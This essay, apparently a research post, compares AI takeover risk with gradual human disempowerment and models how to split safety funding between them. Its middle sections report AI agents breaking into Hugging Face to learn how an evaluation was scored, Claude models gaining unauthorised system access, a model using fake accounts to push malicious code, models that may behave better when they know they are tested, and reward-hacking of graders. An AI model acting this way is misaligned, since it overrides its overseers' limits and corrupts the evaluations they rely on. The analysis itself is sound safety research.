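Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that humanity might avoid an AI takeover without handling the problem at all well. He called this "success without dignity", in answer to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects failure and had urged people to aim to die with dignity. Karnofsky gave humanity a better than 10 per cent chance of avoiding takeover even if the groups working on misaligned AI grew no larger or more influential and made no surprising discoveries.

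In his story, developers first have to build safe AI that is roughly as capable as a person. He thought this might be extremely hard or almost trivial. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may already have a good idea of what its supervisor wants, and a little more training might be enough to make it act accordingly. Fooling the supervisor might be too difficult for a human-level system if anyone audits its work. Companies could also train AIs to argue that other AIs are dangerous, or attack their own models to expose bad behaviour, and they might do some of this just to avoid lawsuits.

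Then somebody has to stop everyone else from releasing dangerous systems. By then, safe AIs might greatly outnumber unsafe ones and could do a lot of safety research. They might find a cheap alignment method that developers everywhere adopt, or demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments set up strict monitoring. They might also become so good at patching security holes that defenders could contain even very capable hostile systems.

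Karnofsky considered three objections. AI might pass human level too quickly for safe human-level systems to help. Human-level ability might come with ambitious goals. And a few hostile systems might do irreparable damage even if heavily outnumbered. He thought each objection was plausible but less than 50 per cent likely to be right. Together they could still be a serious problem. If each independently had a 40 per cent chance of being right, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one was right. The remaining 22 per cent chance that all three were wrong is consistent with his modest claim.

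Karnofsky also observed that successful efforts often look messy up close. His examples include the eradication of smallpox and whatever has prevented any nuclear detonation outside tests since 1945. A bed net full of holes may still protect the person under it. He saw this as a reason to work harder, because if the outcome could go either way, every small improvement raises the odds of success.

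Part of his optimism came from how companies trained AI in 2023. They mostly taught models to predict text and used little reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. He guessed that this would change for the worse, and it has. Companies now use reinforcement learning heavily, often on long tasks, which gives a model more opportunities to earn rewards by deceiving the grader. This makes the lucky first stage harder to count on than it was when he wrote.

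Lucky survivors would face the slow threat with something like today's parliaments and regulators, possibly very soon. Karnofsky expected aligned human-level AI to transform the world so thoroughly that nearly any outcome would be possible. But his story does not rely on luck throughout, because the monitoring regime in its second stage is a form of governance, built late and with AI's help. He allowed that this regime could be very aggressive if one government had a large enough lead to stop everyone else's development. Lucky survivors could therefore face concentrated power too.

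### Repeated luck

The case for expecting survivors to be well governed is stronger if the danger keeps coming back. Cappelen and colleagues mention a story in which hostile AIs try repeatedly to destroy humanity and happen to fail each time, and they point out that this would take repeated luck. A world with an even chance of surviving each attempt has only a 3 per cent chance of surviving five, compared with 77 per cent for a world with a 95 per cent chance each time. If the fast threat is a single crisis, many of the survivors may just be lucky, but few worlds without good defences would survive a long series of attempts.

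### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that good defences might make things worse. They imagine a rock climber four feet off the ground who is certain to fall at some point and asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so giving it to her could mean she dies instead of breaking bones.

Their argument about AI has the same form. They assume that a safety failure is certain, something like an event that kills at least 10,000 people. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. If we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse, we shouldn't make AI safer. The three philosophers find this conclusion highly implausible and offer the argument as a puzzle about which premise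 to reject.

Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. The paper argues in response that all safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and that protection needs precision while destruction does not. Using AI to improve safety may not be enough either, because the balance between harm and protection would fluctuate and harm would get ahead at some point.

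Another reply is to limit the damage. The philosophers do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, but they doubt that these would contain the worst disasters. Some losses are irreversible, and a measure that also delays failure would leave people facing a more powerful AI when failure comes.

A third group of replies concerns more than the first failure. People might learn from that failure, AI's benefits might outweigh it, or it might be only one of several disasters that are coming regardless. In the paper's example of the last possibility, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. We should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. The philosophers agree, but think AI may be different because an early disaster might make later ones less likely.

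The argument depends heavily on failure being certain. If the climber has a good chance of reaching the top, chalk may well be worth the risk. The argument is still a useful warning about survivors, because the height of the climb can represent dependence on AI as well as AI's power. A company that loses control of its AI in 2027 can go back to its human staff, but by 2040 it may have none. A world that gets past each early failure without changing course could face the slow threat with fewer ways to recover.

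*AI Survival Stories* gives an example of a prevented disaster that people would have learned from. In 2030, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and in 2040 a more powerful system destroys humanity. For a city of a million people, saving it would lead to more deaths on average than it prevented if its destruction would have cut the chance of extinction by more than about one in 8,000. That is a low threshold, but losing a city could also start a war or a rush to build military AI. If that raised the chance of extinction by even one in 8,000, the loss would be worse still for humanity as a whole.

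Cappelen and colleagues recommend making better use of accidents that happen, including near-accidents, to win support for a ban. They do not conclude that any particular accident should be allowed to happen. People could learn from near-accidents without the deaths, and the incidents of 2026 are an early test of whether they do.

### Why the risk was low in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives several separate reasons for thinking that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment. If a model were secretly misaligned throughout its behaviour, the company claims only that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent the worst outcomes.

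Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but redacted nothing.

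Survival here depends on a temporary technical plateau. METR had seen a similar pattern in the spring, when it examined Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the claim, but only because other evidence indicated that the model could not do the research. It found Anthropic's own case inadequate, partly because of a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

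By November the margin looked smaller. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes an independent analysis that found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

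Known gaps in the safeguards also suggest some luck. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its automated screening for chemical and biological dangers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other lapses that the company disclosed, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Avoiding a disaster despite these lapses is not a sign of care, though disclosing them is.

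Some of the models' good behaviour may be genuine, though. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones.

### What followed the incidents of July 2026

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigators found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored.

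At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, which the company found only in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. In all four, a configuration error connected Claude to the open internet during an exercise it had been told was a simulation.

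Some responses clearly followed from these events. Anthropic widened its search for similar cases after finding the fourth. On September 30, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, where METR's president discussed the Hugging Face break-in (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

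The case that the break-in led to the White House accord is weaker. President Trump and leading AI companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord came about two months after the break-in, but the timing doesn't show that the break-in caused it. Outside scrutiny was already growing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had taken part in a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents inside companies months before July, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. The incidents may have sped up a process that had already begun.

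The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's decision in October to give six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), the company has no veto over what they publish about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors.

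Cappelen and colleagues warned that people would be tempted to blame accidents on human error instead of the AI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a criticism by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that closely matches this warning. Anthropic had told Congress in writing that its incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not evidence of misaligned goals, and it later retreated from that position. The misconfiguration was real, but it explains Claude's access to the internet better than its actions there.

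Calvin also objected that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show its models were safe. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility but conceded that the company could have handled some other matters better. He pointed to sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular.

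Auditors and safety teams would help a world survive the fast threat through oversight. They could also leave behind skilled inspectors and companies used to outside inspection. But these measures address how companies control their models, and gradual disempowerment could proceed even if every company kept control of its models.

### Signs of care and signs of luck

If the models of July 2026 could not have taken over whatever anyone did, careful and careless companies would have had the same record, so a year without a takeover is little evidence of skill. Survival becomes informative only when AI is capable enough for carelessness to be deadly. Even then, the evidence may be weak, because humanity has only one try, while poker players need many thousands of hands to tell skill from luck.

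Encouraging statistics can also mislead. American officials in the Vietnam War tracked casualties and kill ratios, and these figures improved while the United States was losing. Reported AI incidents could fall because models behave better, because monitoring is weaker, or because models hide their behaviour more skilfully.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute of this kind. During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being tested. Good behaviour from a model with no reason to suspect a test would be better evidence of care.

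Who finds the failures, and how soon, also matters. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, so a prompt response can't be what kept it from becoming something worse. The later search is more reassuring. Anthropic already knew of four incidents when it scanned about 481 million transcripts, and the scan found the same four and no others as serious. This overlap suggests that few serious incidents were missed both times, just as ecologists infer that few fish in a lake have gone uncaught when nearly all the fish in a second catch were marked in the first.

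This suggests that few similar incidents remain hidden in those records, but only if the two searches tended to miss different cases. Both relied partly on AI to pick out suspicious transcripts, so if one search missed a case, the other might well have missed it too. Companies could measure more directly how many incidents they miss by planting fake ones and counting how many their monitors catch.

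Restraint before a disaster is another sign of good governance, especially when it is expensive. Withholding a profitable model because of a test result is stronger evidence than withdrawing it after an attack. The most convincing evidence would be a future review that found that models had become capable of causing a catastrophe but that safeguards had kept the risk low.

A government's treatment of AI that works well helps show how it would handle the slow threat. A government that acts only against dangerous systems has not yet shown that it can turn down useful ones. A ministry might show this by paying to keep enough trained staff to run a service without AI, or a parliament might do so by taking back a decision it had delegated to a machine that was making few mistakes.

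## Whether work on the slow threat can wait for the survivors

We may lose nothing by deferring work on the slow threat, which means leaving it to the people who survive the fast one. They would know more than we do about the world they were living in, and they might have very capable AI to help them. If they would do the same work in time, doing it now would achieve little.

### The counterfactual share

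The counterfactual share, c, is the part of today's work on the slow threat that survivors would not have supplied in time themselves. It reduces the value of early work in the same way as the survival factor:

gain = S1 × improvement in S2 × c × W

Suppose a project would raise S2 by one percentage point if survivors did none of the same work, but they would do four-fifths of it anyway. With Critch's figure of 65 per cent for S1, the project adds 0.13 percentage points to the chance of getting past both threats. The risk of not surviving the fast threat reduces the project's value by about a third, and the work survivors would do anyway reduces the remainder by four-fifths.

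On the same figures, a point of S2 is worth nearly three times as much as a point of S1. Early work on the slow threat loses that advantage if c is below about 35 per cent. Work on the fast threat also has a counterfactual share, because somebody else might do it next year, although nobody can do it after a takeover. Strictly, then, the threshold applies to the ratio of the slow threat's share to the fast threat's.

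Slow-threat work pays off only if humanity survives the fast threat, whether the work is done now or later, so the chance of survival doesn't help in choosing between the two. A learner driver who delays a lesson until she has passed her theory test saves the price of the lesson if she fails. A funder who sets money aside for survivors saves nothing if a takeover happens, because nobody will be left to spend it. The main reason to defer slow-threat work is that people and money can go to the fast threat in the meantime.

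### Early and late work

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) gives one reason to postpone work and several to start early. The reason to postpone is that we see distant problems poorly, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safe, then learn that a different danger mattered more or that ordinary AI research would have produced the same results. Work on the slow threat seems especially prone to this problem, since anyone who drafts a tax system for an automated economy today has to guess who will own the machines.

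Some work gains from an early start. Course setting, which means finding out whether a whole effort is heading in the right direction, is worth more before people have spent years going the wrong way. Self-improvement also benefits, since a student who gets a degree early has more years to use it. Recruiting early helps too, and Ord thought an hour spent persuading others to join could well produce a hundred hours of work later. But growth slows once the people who are easiest to persuade have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

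He was least sure about serial depth, where each stage of a project has to wait for the one before, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Long chains of research might therefore need an early start, but the business examples he knew of suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

Ord thought it plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that early work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. Together, these guesses imply a hundredfold difference. When he made them, the median expert in a survey of 174 gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, which left about 25 years for a movement to grow. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder is now mid-2028. That leaves little time to build a movement against the fast threat, so Ord's reasoning now favours direct work on it.

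The advice to build capacity first is stronger for the slow threat. A field that grows by 20 per cent a year is two and a half times as large after five years and six times as large after ten. This field would also start from almost nothing, since Jan Kulveit, in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, guesses that fewer than ten economists take the problem seriously. Ord adds that some early research is worth doing for its side effects, because it can show whether a danger is credible and give the subject enough academic standing to attract other researchers.

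### Two models of diminishing returns

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) makes a related comparison, using numerical estimates, between safety work for a world where human-level AI arrives within 20 years of the paper and work for one where it arrives 20 to 70 years after the paper. The value of an extra unit of work is p × m, where p is the probability that we will face the problem and m is the chance that the extra unit solves it.

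To estimate m, he assumed we know little about how hard the problem is. It might take ten researcher-years or ten thousand. When the uncertainty is that wide, each tenfold increase in effort adds roughly the same amount to the chance of success, so the chance rises with the logarithm of total effort. An extra unit of work then adds an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is the total work the problem will receive before we need the solution. So an extra unit adds ten times as much to the chance of success on a problem that will get 10 units as on one that will get 100.

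Cotton-Barratt also allowed for nearsightedness with a factor n for how relevant today's work will prove to be. Writing E for early AI and L for later AI,

value of E work / value of L work = p(E)/p(L) × n(E)/n(L) × r(L)/r(E)

His colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied guesses for each ratio, and for one more that he needed for a second model:

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
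| Probability, early to later AI | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to later AI | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work ever done, later to early AI | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work done so far, later to early AI | 3 | 1–10 |

The first three medians multiply to 3.3, so an extra unit of work on early AI was worth about three times as much as one on later AI, even though early AI looked less than a quarter as likely. This is because many more people would have time to work on the later problem.

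That calculation assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much others do. The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so if we raise the total done so far by 1 per cent, it stays 1 per cent higher until the solution is needed. With logarithmic returns, 1 per cent more effort is worth the same whether the final total is 100 units or 10,000, so r no longer affects the comparison. The comparison depends instead on how much work each problem has already received, since one unit is a larger percentage of a smaller total. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on later AI worth about 1.5 times as much as work on early AI.

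Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He concluded that neither kind of work was several orders of magnitude better than the other, and that early AI probably deserved more attention than it was getting.

The inputs are dated guesses by five to eight people, and the extremes of their ranges would put the first model's answer anywhere from 0.12 to about 150. "Early" meant before 2035, which most forecasters then thought unlikely and many now expect. He also warned that the result depended heavily on the logarithm. If success rose with the square root of effort instead, a tenfold difference in total effort would change the value of a unit of effort only about threefold, and his medians would give 1.04, almost a tie.

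His reasoning is still useful for the slow threat, but it needs an adjustment because a single world can face both a takeover and gradual disempowerment, whereas early and late AI are alternatives. An appendix to the paper specifies that p is the absolute probability of having to face a problem. For the slow threat, p is therefore the survival factor, and multiplying by that factor again would discount the threat twice.

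The models also give a formula for the counterfactual share. Suppose the world does h units of work on the slow threat before the fast threat has passed, and survivors bring the total to r. An extra early unit is worth 1/h if survivors do nothing and 1/r if they do their part. The ratio between these is c, so

c = h / r

If we do 10 units of work beforehand and survivors do 90, c is 10 per cent, assuming survivors would do their 90 units whatever we did. If early work attracts later work in proportion, as in the growth model, 10 per cent more early work means 10 per cent more work in total, and c is effectively 100 per cent. The option of leaving work to survivors therefore reduces the value of early work much less when that work trains people or starts institutions than when it produces answers survivors would have found themselves.

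### Survivors with few resources

We don't know what r will be. Cotton-Barratt notes that the right quantity is therefore the average of 1/r, so using the average of r in the formula gives the wrong answer.

Suppose the 69 per cent of surviving worlds that are careful put 100 units of work into the slow threat, and the other 31 per cent put in 10. At the average of 72 units, an extra unit would be worth 1/72, or 0.014. But an extra unit is worth 0.01 in the careful worlds and 0.1 in the others, which averages 0.038. Early work is therefore worth 2.7 times as much as the figure calculated from average resources. The poorly resourced worlds account for 82 per cent of its value, although they make up less than a third of surviving worlds.

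This favours work that survivors could use with little money and few experts, such as a draft law or a tested procedure for running a ministry when its AI fails. The value of the work also depends on whether survivors are willing to use it. A world may have few people working on the slow threat because nobody in charge is interested. If survivors in the poorly resourced worlds would ignore three-quarters of what we left them, the value would fall to 0.015, barely above the figure from the simple average.

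The averaging matters even more if AI does the work. Suppose 90 per cent of surviving worlds can put in 10,000 units of work with AI's help, and the remaining 10 per cent get no useful help and put in 10. The average is about 9,000 units, which makes early work look almost worthless. The true value of early work is 91 times higher than a calculation from that average gives, and 99 per cent of it comes from the worlds without help. It therefore depends mainly on how often AI provides no useful help, and hardly at all on how much AI could achieve at its best.

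### Whether aligned AI would keep people in power

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks such failures would be rare, as he explained in an exchange with Kulveit and others about the gradual disempowerment paper. He assumes that developers have solved alignment, so that each AI serves the person it works for. People would then ask their AIs where a proposed change was likely to lead, and if the answer was that everyone would lose power, they would do something else. Shareholders and officials have obvious reasons to keep control of their organisations, and Greenblatt expects them to be too savvy to give it up.

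Greenblatt also doesn't think people would need to cooperate for this to work. Humans own nearly all the wealth at the start, and an aligned AI can use any strategy for its owner that a ruthless rival could use for itself, so humans should keep roughly their initial share of influence. Theorists call this the strategy-stealing assumption. Keeping people alive would cost little, since feeding everyone takes about 1 per cent of world output today. Greenblatt worries that some people would use AI to seize power from others, but regards that as a different problem with different remedies.

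*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests postponing work on the slow threat because a gradual process gives people time to understand it as it unfolds and to respond better than we could today. With a takeover or a coup, it may be too late to respond once the threat is apparent, and powerful opponents will be resisting. During a gradual process, millions of AIs thinking more than a hundred times as fast as humans could also work on improving alignment. If they were aligned well enough to make some progress, each improvement would help with the next.

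Kulveit's reply starts with how people would get such an AI. He argues that a large company or a government will build superintelligence, not someone in a garage who wants it to represent them personally. By then, weaker AI will already have spread through that institution and changed its incentives. He accepts that this might be just another problem that better thinking can solve. But he thinks somebody would have to redistribute power radically before each person could have an AI that serves them faithfully.

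In the exchange, he argued that even prime ministers and chief executives mostly serve the institutions they lead, often while sincerely believing they are in charge. He imagined asking a wise, well-behaved AI whether people were losing control. The AI says they are, and that only a massive reform of government would help. It then says it can't advise on destabilising the government, because that would be against the law, and offers some mental health tips.

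Kulveit also pointed to Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Officials collect taxes in the king's name, as they have for centuries, but the king no longer has much say over the money. One reader objected that English kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The objection is fair, and it makes the monarchy a poor example of unnoticed drift, but the monarchy still shows that formal authority can last long after the power has gone.

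The other reply is about competition. A defender of the paper described two groups of people, each with its own AI, where only the more powerful group survives the week. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. Group B gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. Group A wins, but its people no longer have any power. An organisation that gives its staff days to consider what an AI could settle in seconds would be in group B's position.

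Greenblatt reworked the example as two AI companies, A and B, either of which might be up to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely. If alignment is solved, B's AI can compete as hard as A's and leave the long-run decisions to its owners, so B wins about half the time. If alignment isn't solved, B might stop for a month to work on it, with an even chance of success. B would still be ahead in a third of cases, so its chance of winning with its people in control would be one in six, a large but one-time drop from about one in two.

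Much of the disagreement is about whether a group that keeps people in charge loses influence once or every year. A group that loses two-thirds of its influence once still has a third, but one that loses 5 per cent of its remaining influence every year has about 8 per cent left after 50 years, however good the advice it receives.

Duvenaud credits Greenblatt with raising an obvious objection that the paper hadn't directly addressed, and concedes that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough. But he isn't convinced that faithful personal AIs could solve collective problems. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a superhuman diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might invent new kinds of threat and precommitment that make a settlement harder. He considers it an open question whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

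He also compares our future to that of monkeys in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them. The representatives can't earn as much as people who pursue their own business, so their influence shrinks, while companies and governments keep bidding for the land. Even monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell, and then rent bankrupts them.

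The comparison assumes that much of the wealth belongs to parties with no loyalty to the monkeys. Greenblatt would deny that this must happen if every AI has a human owner. His argument is strong against the claim that all of humanity would lose power, since somebody with a lot to lose could ask for advice and act on it. It applies much less to people who own little and whose labour no longer matters. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself predicts that economic power will become highly concentrated. Leaving the slow threat to aligned AI therefore means leaving it to whoever the AI obeys, and they may not see their own position as a problem.

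In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) has since proposed spreading that help more widely by requiring AI developers to let outside firms adjust their models in depth. Competing firms could then align models with many different users, without the security risks of publishing the models outright. Such a rule would probably be easier to pass before a few companies become extremely powerful, so even the remedy that relies on aligned AI may need some early work.

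People may also fail to ask for advice, or dislike what they hear. Leaders could already do better by taking the good advice available to them. One participant in the debate observed that Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists about price controls, and asked why access to an AI would have changed his policy.

### Problems that might be too hard

By contrast, Michael Dickens doesn't expect conventional research to solve what he calls "post-alignment problems" in time if transformative AI arrives within ten years. These are the existential problems that would remain after developers had solved alignment, including gradual disempowerment, the welfare of AI systems and serious moral error. Philosophers have made little progress on comparable problems in 300 years, and failing to solve even one could be catastrophic.

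Dickens thinks the improvement in S2 would be small, whatever the value of c. He also has doubts about the survivors. He thinks AI will probably be better at AI research than at philosophy, because nobody knows how to grade philosophical answers well enough to train a model on them. So superintelligence may arrive before AI has done the necessary thinking. Even a correct answer might change nothing, since factory farming continues even though, Dickens says, nearly all moral philosophers agree that it is wrong.

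He considers building human-level AI assistants and then stopping there while they help with these problems, or steering a superintelligence towards them. On balance he prefers to pause AI development, though he doubts this is achievable. A reader replied that human-level AI should be able to solve any problem humans can. This reply addresses whether AI could solve the problems better than it addresses whether there would be enough time.

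Dickens's pessimism seems too strong for gradual disempowerment, because addressing it is partly a matter of designing institutions. The history of work on the fast threat is also encouraging. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, the philosopher William MacAskill recalled that work on AI takeover had seemed very intractable a decade earlier, even to him, and that there was almost nowhere to do it. Years of basic research and new organisations then gave people useful things to do. If the slow threat needs a similar period of preparation, survivors who started from nothing would lose those years to preparing.

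### Lead times and closing windows

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse accept that it is often right to leave problems to a superintelligence. For example, there is little point in screening drug candidates by hand if AI will soon do it far faster, because the early effort helps only until the AI arrives. But they identify several situations in which waiting is a mistake, and most of them apply to gradual disempowerment.

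Some work takes years however clever the people doing it are. Suppose a reform that keeps people in charge of public services takes eight years to put in place, and the fast threat passes in year 5. Suppose also that the last realistic chance to keep control is equally likely to come at any time between year 5 and year 35. A reform started today finishes in year 8 and is in time in 90 per cent of surviving worlds. If survivors start it in year 5, it finishes in year 13 and is in time in 73 per cent. In the other 17 per cent, the reform is in time only if it starts today, so c is 17 divided by 90, or about 19 per cent.

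If the slow threat moves faster and the last chance for reform comes between year 5 and year 15, an early start completes the reform in time in 70 per cent of surviving worlds and a late start in 20 per cent. The counterfactual share, meaning the proportion of the early start's successes that a late start would miss, rises to 71 per cent. Mowshowitz's warning that the gradual process might take only a few years is therefore also a reason not to defer the work.

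AI could also speed up the reform. If it made the work four times as fast from year 5 onwards, survivors starting then would finish in year 7, only 15 months later than a reform begun today. The counterfactual share would drop to 4 per cent with the longer window and 14 per cent with the shorter one. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everything would speed up so much. Negotiating a treaty can take years, politicians serve fixed terms, and decision-makers may not learn the background fast enough once change is under way.

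Another reason to act early is that precedents can last for decades. Governments are already settling norms on autonomous weapons, and these norms may affect how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant agreement had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Early decisions about who is responsible for an AI's actions, or whether an AI may own property, could last as long.

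Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the United States and China promising that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains. Most governments would rather be sure of 20 per cent of the world's power and resources than have a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once one country has won, it has no reason to make the promise. Similarly, voters and investors might accept a broad claim on the profits of automated firms today but resist it once they know which firms have won.

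People may also lose the leverage they would need to act later. Machine-learning researchers could now together refuse to work for companies that crossed certain lines, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most of this influence will disappear once AI does the research. The same is true of anyone who can strike or resign. If that leverage fades as Kulveit and colleagues expect, survivors could understand gradual disempowerment much better than we do but have less power to stop it. This is a serious weakness in the advice to respond as problems emerge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if everyone were losing power, everyone would have a huge incentive to solve the problem, but that incentive would be of limited use once people had lost their leverage.

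People who survived the fast threat might never agree that it was time to act on the slow one, because each change would be small. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. A trigger for gradual disempowerment might be the first year that a government collects more tax from automated firms than from wages. Choosing one now would take very little effort, and survivors could do the detailed work once it was reached.

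Some early work makes later help from AI arrive sooner or reach more people. Officials could learn to use AI advisers and get systems secure enough for sensitive work. Developers could decide how an adviser should respond when a politician asks for help in gaining personal power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that officials already choose advisers largely for loyalty and shared ideology, so building trust in impartial advice may take time. This preparation raises r in worlds that would otherwise have little help, where an extra unit is worth most.

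### Lock-in and human power grabs

Lock-in means that an arrangement, such as a constitution or a ruler's hold on power, becomes so secure that nobody can later change it. If lock-in happens before the survivors start work, they can't make up for what earlier prevention work left undone, so the counterfactual share of that earlier work is close to 100 per cent.

MacAskill thinks lock-in this century is considerably more likely than extinction. Advanced AI could enforce lasting institutions, perhaps under rulers whom technology has made immortal. Space settlement could also cause lock-in, because if star systems are easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first may keep them indefinitely. In the same discussion, hosted by Tremlett, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen judged extinction at least as likely as lock-in. He also worried that the effects of attempts to improve values and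 institutions would fade over time unless something locked them in. That is a problem for early work on the slow threat, because a reform can't help survivors if governments abandon it before the fast threat has passed.

MacAskill also disagreed with Greg Colbourn, a donor and campaigner for a global moratorium on superintelligence, who wanted to go all out to prevent extinction first and deal with other problems afterwards, when there would be more time to think. MacAskill replied that this approach often works, but not always. He argued that human power grabs should become possible before AI takeover, because people who already command armies or companies could seize control with less capable AI than a takeover by an AI starting with almost nothing would require.

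Colbourn doubted that the gap would be more than a few months. An AI that could do the work of a military superpower could also do most AI research, which would soon produce a superintelligence. The new rulers would then lose power to the AI in turn unless they stopped all further development, which he thought their hubris made unlikely.

A gap of a few months could still be long enough for a coup. If an AI takeover would follow anyway, preventing the coup would change little, so the value of preventing it also depends on surviving the fast threat. But if the coup's leaders kept control of their AI, work on the slow threat would be left to them, and they would probably be unwilling to give up the power they had just seized.

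Moorhouse answers the broader charge that takeover makes every other problem irrelevant by comparing two people, one who puts the chance of takeover at 60 per cent and one who puts it at 1 per cent. If tractability and neglect are equal, the first should think work on takeover 60 times as important as the second does. But the first should still think other work about 0.4 times as important as the second does, since 40 per cent of worlds escape takeover instead of 99 per cent. A critic who put the risk near 90 per cent accepted this reasoning, which makes the figure about 0.1, but added that the only way to avoid takeover was to stop building superintelligence, which would make the other work unnecessary. That last step doesn't follow for gradual disempowerment, because firms and ministries could go on replacing people with the AI they already had, and no superintelligence would be available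 to help.

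## Dividing effort between the two threats

Moorhouse's comparison assumes that the two threats are equally tractable and equally neglected, but a funder has to estimate how tractable and neglected each one is. Even if a percentage point of survival probability is heavily discounted for one threat, the next million dollars can still be better spent there if raising the probability is cheap enough.

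### A break-even rule

Let b1 be the number of percentage points that a unit of work, such as a million dollars, would add to the chance of surviving the fast threat. Let b2 be the number it would add to the chance of getting past the slow threat if survivors did none of the same work. A point of slow survival is worth S1 × c, the survival factor times the counterfactual share. A point of fast survival is worth S2*, the chance of getting past the slow threat in the worlds that the extra effort saves. The next unit should go to the slow threat if

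S1 × c × b2 > S2* × b1

The break-even ratio is S2* / (S1 × c). Work on the slow threat is the better choice if a unit of work gains more than this many points against the slow threat for each point it would gain against the fast one. The table gives this ratio for three views of the risks, assuming for now that rescued worlds do as well as other survivors. The middle row uses Critch's figures.

| Fast risk | Conditional slow risk | Ratio if c is 100% | Ratio if c is 50% | Ratio if c is 20% |
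|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 35% | 77% | 0.36 | 0.71 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 50% | 5.0 | 10 | 25 |

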